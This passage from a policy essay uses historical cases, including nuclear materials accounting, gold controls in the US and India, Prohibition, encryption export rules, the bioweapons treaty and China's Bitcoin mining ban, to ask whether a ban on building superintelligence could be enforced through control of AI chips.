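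The larger alternative is resilience, which means making society harder to damage instead of restricting access to dangerous technology. Its supporters want protective inventions to arrive before the threats do. In biology, that could mean better air filters and earlier detection of outbreaks. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has promoted a version called "d/acc" (the *d* stands mainly for defence). Nielsen likes the idea but points out that markets supply too little protection, because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. He suggests taxing AI companies for the harm they cause, much as a carbon tax charges polluters.

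Defences may come too late, or not at all. Scher and colleagues expect AI to make some attacks cheap and almost impossible to defend against, and give biological weapons as a possible example. In other cases, attackers may have a head start. Engineers might eventually secure all the software that hospitals and power grids depend on, but AI systems able to break into it could appear first. Superintelligence might also create kinds of weapon that nobody has thought to prepare for.

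*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a related reason for pessimism, which is that defence would have to work in every field where AI could enable mass destruction. A defence with a 90% chance of working in each of ten independent fields would have only about a 35% chance of working in all ten. The paper still says that defensive technology could avert some of the risks.

Resilience may also require surveillance. It assumes that advanced AI will spread to many users, eventually including terrorists, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that governments might then need to monitor people to prevent attacks. AI systems could do the monitoring and then have their memories wiped to protect privacy. Even so, a government that let everyone have dangerous AI might have to watch far more people than one that stopped a few companies from building it.

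## Were nuclear materials and gold controllable because they were scarce?

Rarity in nature does not by itself make a material easy to control. Uranium makes up nearly three parts per million of the Earth's crust, more than silver. Gold makes up only a few parts per billion, so it is several hundred times rarer than uranium, yet governments have had more trouble controlling it. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, while India gave up on gold control in 1990, when smugglers were bringing in about 170 tonnes a year.

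### The attempt to corner uranium ore

The first effort to keep the bomb from other countries relied on the scarcity of uranium ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, wanted to find the world's uranium and buy the rights to it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), his staff gathered information on more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust to do the buying. The Trust obtained exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, and the Brazilian and Dutch governments agreed to keep their supplies from the Soviet Union.

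By December 1945 the effort seemed to have worked. In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, a secret letter to the secretary of war, Groves (1945) estimated that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. But he also estimated that they had only 35% of the large low-grade deposits that a government could mine over ten years or more if it ignored costs, with the rest in Russia and Argentina. He thought Soviet ore was "far inferior" and probably could not be mined unless someone completely disregarded the cost of production.

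*Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* (Medvedev, 2015) dates the Soviet atomic era from a secret decision in November 1942 to mine uranium in Tajikistan, where people had known of the ore since the beginning of the century. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) traces the bomb project back further, to a Central Asian radium mine and the scientists who prospected for radioactive minerals. In August 1945 the Red Army occupied the Jáchymov mines in Czechoslovakia. The richest uranium deposits in Europe lay just across the border, in the Soviet zone of Germany, though nobody knew it yet.

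By 1948 the Soviet Union was mining enough ore for an industrial programme. It tested a bomb in 1949, although American officials had thought 1953 was the earliest probable date.

The Trust may have delayed the Soviet programme, which was short of ore early on. But Groves's 97% covered only the mines that were already open, and a government that wants uranium badly enough will open others. Groves also counted on other shortages, writing in 1948 that the Soviet Union did not have enough precision industry, skilled workers or scientists to repeat what the Americans had done. He was wrong about the Soviet Union, but later controls have depended much more on the difficulty of the industrial work than on the scarcity of ore.

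### A plan to own the mines

In March 1946 the US State Department released a plan for international control of atomic energy, drafted by a board of consultants under David Lilienthal for a committee under Dean Acheson. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* begins with raw materials. Uranium is the only reasonably abundant natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. Thorium is somewhat more common, but it can't be used in a bomb without uranium to start the process. The consultants wrote that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy came from "clay or iron", which is close to the thought experiment Bostrom published in 2019. They knew that small amounts of uranium occur almost everywhere, but experts told them that rich deposits form only under very special geological conditions, so the areas to watch would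 be limited.

They then considered whether inspectors could enforce a simple promise not to build bombs, and concluded unanimously that inspectors could not do it alone. Their reasons resemble the objections that people now make to inspecting AI:

- Peaceful and military work are identical for much of their course, so an inspector would have to work out what the operator intended.
- A single plant enriching uranium by gas diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments.
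- The inspectors would have to know as much as the operators, but few first-rate scientists would want to spend their careers on police work.
- Large numbers of foreigners asking questions would expose industrial secrets and cause resentment.

Koonin and others argue that AI differs from nuclear technology because forbidden computing looks like permitted computing. But in 1946, the people planning nuclear control thought that forbidden nuclear work would also look like permitted work.

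The consultants proposed taking dangerous work away from national governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines, the refineries, the plants that separated isotopes and the reactors that made plutonium. It would lease out material that it considered unsuitable for bombs, and leave most research to universities and companies. Nobody else could lawfully mine uranium for any purpose. The consultants thought this would make cheating much easier to spot, because inspectors would not need to establish what an unauthorised mine was for.

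The United States took a modified version of the plan to the United Nations, the Soviet Union rejected it, and nobody created the Authority. So the plan shows the reasoning of well-informed people, but it isn't evidence that their scheme would have worked. Its main idea reappears in the hardwired pause for AI. If factories are banned from making chips capable of frontier training, an inspector who finds a factory making them has found a violation, whatever the chips are for. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, owners keep such chips and inspectors have to check how the owners use them, which Lilienthal's consultants would probably have recognised as the harder task.

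### Why control moved to enrichment

Uranium ore needs extensive processing before it can be used in a bomb. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. In a centrifuge plant, operators turn the uranium into a gas and spin it very fast, so that the heavier molecules drift outwards. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so the gas must pass through many in turn. Fuel for power stations is usually enriched to 3% to 5% uranium-235, and uranium for bombs to about 90%.

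The amount of natural uranium this takes follows from the fact that no uranium-235 disappears along the way. If the feed, product and waste have uranium-235 shares *f*, *p* and *w*, then each kilogram of product needs

(*p* − *w*) / (*f* − *w*) kilograms of feed.

Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235 takes about 220 kilograms of natural uranium, assuming the natural uranium contains 0.71% uranium-235 and the waste 0.3%. Enough enriched uranium for a bomb would therefore require about six tonnes of natural uranium. The world's mines produce tens of thousands of tonnes a year, enough for thousands of bombs, so ore is not scarce enough to prevent people from making them.

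The other route to a bomb uses plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Reprocessing separates the plutonium from the used fuel, which is so radioactive that workers must handle it remotely from behind thick shielding. A state that wants to make its own bomb material therefore needs either an enrichment plant or a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Nuclear controls now concentrate on these facilities.

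The IAEA's accounting rules reflect this priority. They exclude ore from the definition of nuclear material and start with the concentrate that ore-processing plants produce. For some purposes, inspectors measure material in effective kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, this is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A tonne of uranium enriched to 90% counts as 810 effective kilograms, 8,100 times as much as a tonne of natural uranium, although both contain the same amount of the same element.

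### How inspectors keep the accounts

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. It also estimates how quickly a state that already had the equipment could turn each type of material into metal bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
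| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3 to 12 months |

A significant quantity of uranium metal enriched to 90% would take up only about a litre and a half. The metal is about as dense as gold and nearly as easy to hide, so inspectors would have almost no hope of finding it after someone had made and removed it. They try instead to track the material through every plant that handles it.

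They do this much as auditors follow money. For each part of a plant, they take the opening stock, add what has come in, subtract what has gone out and compare the result with a physical count:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock.

The answer is rarely zero, even when nothing has been stolen, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to the insides of pipes. If a large reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its accounts are uncertain by 0.5%, the uncertainty is 40 kilograms, or five significant quantities. A thief who took a little at a time might stay within the expected error. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras, environmental samples and visits at short notice.

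Civil enrichment also makes nuclear materials harder to control. Enriching natural uranium to the 4% used in power stations takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach the 90% used in weapons. A state with a large civil plant has therefore lawfully done most of the enrichment work for a bomb, which is why the Iran deal limited the country's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium.

### The non-proliferation record

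In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. In 2025 there were nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. About a dozen others, including Sweden, Taiwan, South Korea and Libya, seriously pursued nuclear weapons but stopped.

The main treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, lets five states keep their weapons and requires all other members to forgo them in return for help with civil nuclear power. Inspections and export controls support it, as does pressure from powerful governments on countries that seem to want a bomb.

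No state that promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons has built one while still a member. But Israel, India and Pakistan built theirs without ever joining, and North Korea left before building its own. The IAEA still inspects particular sites in India, Israel and Pakistan. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency found that the material and facilities under safeguards there had remained in peaceful use. That finding is presumably correct, but it does not cover the three countries' weapons.

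The best-known failures happened in different ways:

- *Iraq* was a treaty member and let inspectors visit its declared sites in the 1980s, while it secretly tried to enrich uranium elsewhere. One of its methods used electromagnets, a technique that the United States had used in the war and later described openly. Inspectors learned the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.
- *North Korea* gave inspectors figures for its plutonium in 1992 that did not match their samples. So the accounting worked, but other governments could not agree on a response that stopped the programme. The country announced its final withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.
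- *Abdul Qadeer Khan*, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's bomb programme, with parts from Western firms. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The supply of ore did not decide whether any of these programmes succeeded. Khan's network is the strongest evidence among them against the idea of a manufacturing chokepoint, because it showed that a buyer could assemble an enrichment programme from stolen drawings and parts ordered from many ordinary companies. Even so, Pakistan needed years of government-backed work, and Libya never assembled its centrifuges into a working plant.

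After Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered, the IAEA sought wider powers. Its 1997 model protocol lets inspectors look for undeclared work as well as check declared work. If a state accepts the protocol, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material there is in peaceful use. Under the older rules, it could conclude this only about declared material.

It is hard to say how much of the record these controls explain. Several states that stopped pursuing a bomb had powerful allies who promised to defend them or threatened to withdraw support, and some apparently decided that a bomb would make them less safe. Difficult manufacturing helped because it gave those other pressures years to take effect.

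### American gold, 1933 to 1974

On 5 April 1933 President Roosevelt ordered Americans to hand their gold to the Federal Reserve Banks by 1 May. His order, Executive Order 6102, covered gold coins, bars and certificates (paper money backed by gold). People could keep rare coins, reasonable amounts for industry and the arts, and up to $100 each in coins and certificates. A stricter order in December ended the $100 allowance. The government paid $20.67 an ounce, but by the final deadline in January 1934 the market price was about $33, so anyone who handed in gold at that point lost more than a third of its value.

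Many people did not obey the order. Gold coin held outside the Treasury and the Federal Reserve fell from $571 million at the end of February 1933 to $367 million in March, during the banking crisis and before the order. Over the next ten months, for most of which the order was in force, it fell by only another $80 million, to $287 million.

The Federal Reserve assumed that most of the missing $287 million in gold coin was lost, abroad or in collections, and dropped it from the statistics. Economic historians later estimated that people could have lost about $13 million and taken at most about $80 million abroad without any record. Owners handed in less than $12 million between 1934 and 1960. That leaves at least $180 million, or some 270 tonnes, and the historians concluded that most of the missing coin had stayed in private hands illegally. If they are right, Americans kept between a third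 and a half of the coin they had held before the crisis.

Holders returned gold certificates more readily than coins. The amount outstanding fell from $649 million to $178 million in the same eleven months, partly because banks held many of the certificates. A certificate is also worth only what the government will give for it, unlike a coin, which contains gold.

The policy largely achieved its purpose despite the hoarding. Roosevelt wanted to lower the dollar's value in gold and so raise prices, especially farm prices. Most of the country's monetary gold was already in official vaults, so the hoarded coins could not prevent a devaluation. According to Federal Reserve History's *Roosevelt's Gold Program*, scholars believe the resulting rise in prices helped the economy recover from the Depression. Americans regained the right to own gold freely at the end of 1974.

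### Indian gold, 1947 to 1992

India had the much harder aim of stopping people from buying gold. It mined only about two tonnes a year by the 1970s, so nearly all new gold had to come from abroad. The country had little foreign currency, and the government banned gold imports in 1947. Sanna, Vasudevan and colleagues (1992) describe what followed in *Gold Mobilisation as an Instrument of External Adjustment*, a study for the Reserve Bank of India.

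In January 1963, soon after a war with China, India's government extended its controls to gold already in the country. Goldsmiths could no longer make ornaments purer than 14 carats, private buyers could not acquire new bars or coins, and dealers needed licences. The government hoped to make smuggled gold harder to sell. But it soon let goldsmiths remake old ornaments at their original purity, and in 1966 it dropped the 14-carat limit. The *Gold (Control) Act, 1968* made the weakened system permanent.

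The government also asked people to exchange their gold for bonds and promised not to ask where it came from. Three bond issues in the 1960s brought in 36 tonnes, around 1% of the country's gold.

Smuggling rose and fell with the price of gold. Gold usually cost much more in Bombay than in London, and the difference was the smuggler's gross profit.

| Year | Bombay price compared with London | Net smuggling into India |
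|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 6% lower | −9 tonnes |
| 1981 | 33% higher | 25 tonnes |
| 1985 | 67% higher | 123 tonnes |
| 1989 | 60% higher | 173 tonnes |

The same law was in force throughout, but in 1980, when gold was cheaper in India than abroad, more of it left the country than came in. Smuggling followed the price gap only loosely. It was much higher in 1989 than in 1985, although the gap was smaller. Nobody can measure smuggling well, either. Sanna and colleagues put it at 170 tonnes for 1990 but mention another estimate of 240.

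Yearly figures from 1968 to 1990 add up to about 2,000 tonnes of gold smuggled into India. Over roughly the same period, the authorities confiscated 69 tonnes, or about one kilogram in every 30. By the end of 1990, Indians held about 7,000 tonnes of gold, more than twice as much as in 1957.

Parliament abolished the law that June. The *Gold (Control) Repeal Act, 1990* lists social and cultural attachment to gold, a lack of administrative machinery and the harassment of small goldsmiths among the official reasons. Two years later the government began letting Indians returning from abroad bring in gold if they paid a duty, and official imports rose from almost nothing in 1991 to more than 110 tonnes in 1992.

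India's anti-smuggling agency, the Directorate of Revenue Intelligence, reports that gold smuggling almost stopped while duties were modest. The government raised the duty in 2013, and smugglers brought in about 120 tonnes in the financial year 2019–20. Gold was as rare as before, but the higher duty had made smuggling it profitable again.

### Where AI chips fit

These cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one factor, but they make it hard to believe that rarity in nature is what makes a material controllable. The table compares them with advanced AI chips.

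| | Bomb-grade uranium and plutonium | Gold | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Uranium is fairly common, but few plants can make bomb-grade material | Very rare in the ground, with large stocks above it | Mostly ordinary raw materials, but very few firms can make them |
| Ease of concealment | Easy for the finished material, hard for the plants | Very easy | Easy for a few chips, hard for 100,000 in use |
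| Private demand | Almost none | Millions of households | Strong, from businesses around the world |
| Processing sites | A few dozen enrichment and reprocessing plants | Countless workshops, since any goldsmith can melt gold | Factories belonging to a handful of companies |
| Purpose of the control | Stop more states from getting the bomb | Devalue the dollar (US), save foreign currency (India) | Stop anyone from building superintelligence |

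Chips most resemble bomb material in how people make them. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, are generally sceptical of the nuclear comparison, but they accept that both technologies need a physical input few can produce. The openness of AI methods also has a nuclear precedent, since Lilienthal's consultants assumed that competent scientists everywhere knew the basic physics of the bomb.

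Klyman and Piliero think the similarity mostly ends there. They argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, because a power station does not need bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, whereas the same AI model could help design a medicine or a nerve agent. The nuclear line is less clear than they suggest, since some countries reprocess used fuel and put the plutonium back into power stations. But inspectors can at least measure enrichment, and 90% enrichment means the same thing every year, unlike a limit on training compute.

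Private demand makes chips look more like gold than nuclear materials. Hardly anyone outside a government has a use for highly enriched uranium, so nuclear inspectors have never faced a mass market. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. An H100 costs about $30,000, and a card that holds one weighs a kilogram or two. A kilogram of gold cost about $12,300 in London in 1990, so the chip is worth more by weight than gold was then. India's experience with gold suggests that people would smuggle chips if a ban made them much more expensive in one country than in another, and smugglers already supply chips to China.

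Once smuggled, AI chips are harder to use undetected than gold. Even a gram of gold is valuable anywhere, but a single chip is little use for frontier training, and thousands of them in one place are much easier to find. Gold also lasts, so an American who buried coins in 1933 could dig them up in perfect condition in 1975. Chips fail and go out of date, so a hidden cluster needs replacements. Better algorithms would weaken both of these advantages for enforcement.

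The nuclear accounts also offer a standard for chip accounts. If the 100,000 or so chips that frontier training takes were treated as a rough significant quantity, the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for would amount to ten. Many of those chips are probably scattered among small owners who don't intend to break a treaty. But nuclear inspectors would not accept a gap that size merely because the missing material was probably scattered.

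The purpose of the control may matter most. Roosevelt could ignore the gold coins that people kept, because he only needed to change the price of gold. The nuclear regime has survived several new nuclear powers, one every decade or two, because preventing the next arsenal is usually still worthwhile, even though each new one is dangerous. A ban on superintelligence would probably fail the first time anyone built a superintelligent system.

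## How have bans on easily made things fared?

Governments have banned things that people can make in a kitchen, on a laptop or in a fertility clinic. These bans are a closer test of whether prohibition can work without a scarce material than nuclear controls are, because nuclear inspectors can concentrate on a few dozen plants. The most useful cases are alcohol in the United States, strong encryption, biological weapons, cloned or genetically edited babies, and Bitcoin mining in China. Some of these bans failed within months, while the ban on cloning has apparently held for decades.

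### Alcohol in the United States

Anyone with sugar, yeast and water can make alcohol, but from January 1920 the Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned its manufacture, sale, transport and import. Drinking remained legal, and doctors could still prescribe whiskey.

The federal government began enforcing Prohibition with roughly 1,500 agents, about one for every 70,000 Americans, and expected the states to do much of the work. Maryland never passed an enforcement law, and New York repealed its own in 1923. *From Prohibition to Regulation* describes massive, open violation, with smugglers bringing in liquor by sea and people making gin at home, some of it poisonous.

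Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so economists have to infer how much people drank. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel (1991) use statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that consumption first fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% within several years. It hardly changed when Prohibition ended in 1933, and took about another decade to return to roughly where it had been before the ban. The law may therefore have had little effect on drinking by the end, although the Depression had also left people with less to spend on alcohol.

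Later estimates are less favourable to the ban. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concludes that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, find that national Prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes, by about 10% to 20%. They add that federal restrictions before 1920 may have contributed to a decline already under way, so Prohibition may not have caused all of the early fall in drinking.

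The result was weak most obviously because millions of people wanted to drink and saw nothing shameful in it. Miron suggests that it may also have been weak because illegal sellers, who paid no taxes and ignored regulations, did not have to raise prices much. An illegal AI developer could similarly save money by skipping safety tests.

### Strong encryption

Encryption needs only mathematics and an ordinary computer. Researchers published the RSA method in the 1970s, and by the early 1990s a competent programmer could turn it into software that no government could break.

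The United States never banned Americans from using strong encryption software at home, but it classed the software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Companies could generally sell products abroad only if the secret key was no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible keys. In 1995 a French student found one such key in eight days by trying possible keys on otherwise idle computers. Breaking a 128-bit key this way would take about 3 × 10^26 (2^88) times as much work.

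In 1993 the government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while two federal agencies each kept half of a spare key. Police with legal authority could get both halves and listen in. The chip was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government wanted a telephone that the government could tap. A year later the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to keep the encryption while blocking police access.

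Enforcement of the export rules went badly too. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charges. Supporters later printed PGP's source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. He won twice on free-speech grounds, but the appeals court later withdrew its panel's opinion so that it could rehear the case. The government removed most of the restrictions in 2000, before the courts settled the question.

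By then, companies in 35 other countries were making more than 800 encryption products. But the controls left many people outside the United States using browsers with deliberately weak encryption for several years. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, foreign programmers could write it, and a single leaked copy could be duplicated worldwide. An open-weight AI model can spread in much the same way, but a copied training program is of little use without the chips to run it.

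### Biological weapons

Anthrax lives in soil, and the tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 therefore bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, instead of listing forbidden equipment. As a result, whether a laboratory is legal can depend on what its owners intend.

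The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching violators.

The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official guardians, along with the United States and Britain, but broke it with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, many of them under the cover of a civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme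 was only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, cites the case as a warning about agreements that lack effective verification.

The case also shows that relying on whistleblowers is risky, even when a project is very large. One secret police force watched all the employees, and few of them knew about more than their own part of the work.

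Despite this breach, the convention's wider record is fairly good. More than 180 states have joined, no government openly claims to have biological weapons, and no state is known to have used them on a large scale in war since the convention came into force. But the US government believes that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes.

Most armies had limited use for biological weapons, which act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side. The United States gave them up in 1969 while keeping thousands of nuclear weapons. Many people also find deliberate disease repugnant, so anyone caught with these weapons risks condemnation. They are also harder to make than their ingredients suggest. In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese sect with trained scientists, sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, but it had grown a harmless vaccine strain and nobody fell ill.

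### Cloned and genetically edited babies

A fertility clinic has most of what it would need to attempt human cloning or edit the genes of an embryo. The CRISPR method of editing genes has been public since 2012, and laboratories can order the ingredients by post. Scientists have known how to clone a mammal since the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996. Human eggs, women willing to carry the pregnancies, and people skilled at handling embryos are scarce.

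No worldwide treaty forbids human cloning or starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration against human cloning in 2005, but it was not binding and 34 countries voted against it, several because it also condemned cloning embryos for medical research. Most binding rules are national. By 2020 at least 70 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and no country explicitly allowed it. Medical licensing boards, ethics committees and journals do much of the everyday enforcement.

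In November 2018, news broke that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited embryos to try to make children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. A third child was born in 2019. Chinese guidelines had barred such pregnancies since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty, and his team forged an ethics approval. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none had alerted the authorities. The news came out because a journalist found the trial's documents online and He Jiankui had prepared videos to announce his success.

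Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui for creating gene-edited babies, and his university dismissed him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan. It also convicted two colleagues. China then made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos.

Nobody has confirmed another birth from an edited embryo since those three, or any birth of a cloned human. Difficulty is probably not the reason, since American researchers cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells in 2013 and Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018.

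Low demand for cloned or gene-edited babies has made the ban much easier to maintain. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts, and few parents would accept those odds. Couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually have a clinic screen their embryos instead of editing them. A scientist who wants credit for an edited baby also has to make the violation public. These conditions could change if editing became safe and offered something that screening could not. American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing in 2025.

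### Bitcoin mining in China

Bitcoin mining is the closest of these cases to AI, because China banned a way of using computers. Miners run machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and whoever finds a valid answer first earns new bitcoins. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second, usually given in exahashes, each a billion billion guesses. Anyone can buy the machines, and the main running cost is electricity.

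Chinese authorities began closing cryptocurrency mines in June 2021. A notice that September forbade new projects, required existing ones to leave the industry and prohibited disguising a mine as a data centre, according to China Justice Observer. Power companies could no longer supply miners. Officials were also meant to distinguish mining from cloud computing and other digital industries, according to the government's summary on gov.cn. Mining is easier to distinguish from other data-centre work than AI training is, because a Bitcoin machine can do almost nothing except mine.

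China's share of world mining had already dropped from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, so the ban did not cause that part of the decline. What happened next was more dramatic. As Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, reports, world hashrate fell by 38% in June, and the mining that pools recorded in China fell to effectively zero. (Miners join pools to share their winnings, and the pools can see roughly where they connect from.)

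| Date | China's share of world mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

Many miners probably never stopped, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Nobody could have secretly rebuilt a fifth of the world's mining capacity in one month. The miners hid behind foreign internet connections during the crackdown and later felt safe enough to use local ones. They also moved to small, scattered sites and drew electricity from outside the public grid. The figures were never precise, because the pools that supplied the data covered only about 37% of the network in mid-2021.

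Other miners shipped their machines abroad. Between April and August 2021, the American share of mining rose from 16.8% to 35.4% and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%. Kazakhstan then suffered power shortages and began cracking down on miners too. World hashrate fell to 57 exahashes a second in late June, had almost recovered by December, and reached a record 248 in February 2022. China had reduced mining at home, but worldwide mining fell for a few months at most.

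China's ban is still in force, and miners still break it. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, ranks China third in the world, with 12.2% of mining, or about 115 exahashes a second. This estimate comes from an industry firm with its own method, so it is not exactly comparable with the Cambridge series. Before the crackdown, China had 46% of a world total of around 200 exahashes a second, or about 92. Despite their smaller share, China's illegal miners may therefore now make more guesses per second than its legal miners did, although modern machines need less electricity for each guess. A falling share of the world's computing could likewise conceal a growing ability to train dangerous AI models.

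China enforces its ban on cryptocurrency mining in bursts. Crypto Valley Journal's *China bans yuan stablecoins and RWA tokenization in new crypto regulation* (2026) reports that a January raid in Xinjiang took 400,000 machines and 1.3 gigawatts offline. Efforts to curb mining were still on the agenda in November, when the central bank's governor reported on the country's financial work, according to EconoTimes' *China’s State Council Details Oversight of Tokenization, Virtual Currencies* (2026).

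The size of the Xinjiang raid casts doubt on whether hidden data centres can be found from their electricity use. At about one megawatt per 1,000 chips, 1.3 gigawatts could run some 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and this was in a region that the Chinese government watches very closely. But mining is easier to hide than frontier training, because each mining machine works alone and can sit in a shed with a slow internet connection, whereas training chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. Local officials may also have tolerated mines that used surplus power, and they would be less likely to tolerate AI training if Beijing thought it could destroy the country.

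A government can also ban an activity while continuing it itself. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on cryptocurrency mining in May 2026, yet its estimated hashrate rose by 20% in a quarter. According to Philpot, the state does most of the mining and uses the ban to keep private miners off the household electricity grid.

### Lists of technologies that people gave up

Several researchers have looked for more cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. The research group's list, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, has three that it has investigated:

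| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, and accidents alarmed the public |
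| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the Covid pandemic | Ethics boards are more cautious about harm to volunteers than about harm from delay |

These sums are enormous, but nobody could have collected most of the money. A cooler climate would benefit billions of people, few of whom would pay the company that provided it. AI developers can charge for what they make, so they have a stronger reason to continue than the table's first row might suggest. If the estimates of lives lost are even roughly right, people also died because of the restraint.

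AI Impacts lists about a dozen more candidates it has not investigated, among them human genetic engineering and the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" weapons and Edward Teller's proposal for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. By his count, states started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

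Their reasons varied. Fear of the risks and respect for treaties mattered in some cases, but in others, projects lost bureaucratic fights or ran out of money. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas concludes that governments have shown more restraint than one would expect from their narrow interests, and that law and politics offer more ways to encourage restraint than people assume.

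### Why the lists are hard to learn from

Maas thinks that people underestimate how common restraint has been because they remember the weapons countries built better than those that were planned but never built. People may also assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even if its backers gave it up for other reasons.

An equally serious error in the other direction is to treat every abandoned technology as evidence that people can give up something they badly want. Many were bad ideas that nobody much wanted. A nuclear-powered aircraft would have needed heavy shielding to protect its crew, and long-range missiles soon did its job better. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much further.

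What matters for AI is how often people hold back when the temptation is strong. If they gave up *r* strongly tempting technologies and built *b* others, the rate of restraint is

*r* / (*r* + *b*).

A list of abandoned technologies gives only a rough idea of *r* and none of *b*. Suppose that half of Maas's 160 candidates were tempting. If people built 80 other technologies that were equally tempting and dangerous, they held back half the time, but if they built 800, they held back only about 9% of the time. Nobody has compiled a list of such technologies that were built, and it would be hard to decide what belongs on it.

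Secret violations also make it hard to judge whether a ban has worked. In 1985 a historian could reasonably have listed biological weapons as a success for arms control, because the Soviet programme was still hidden. Some bans that seem successful today may prove to have been violated when archives open or somebody defects.

### Which bans held, and where AI stands

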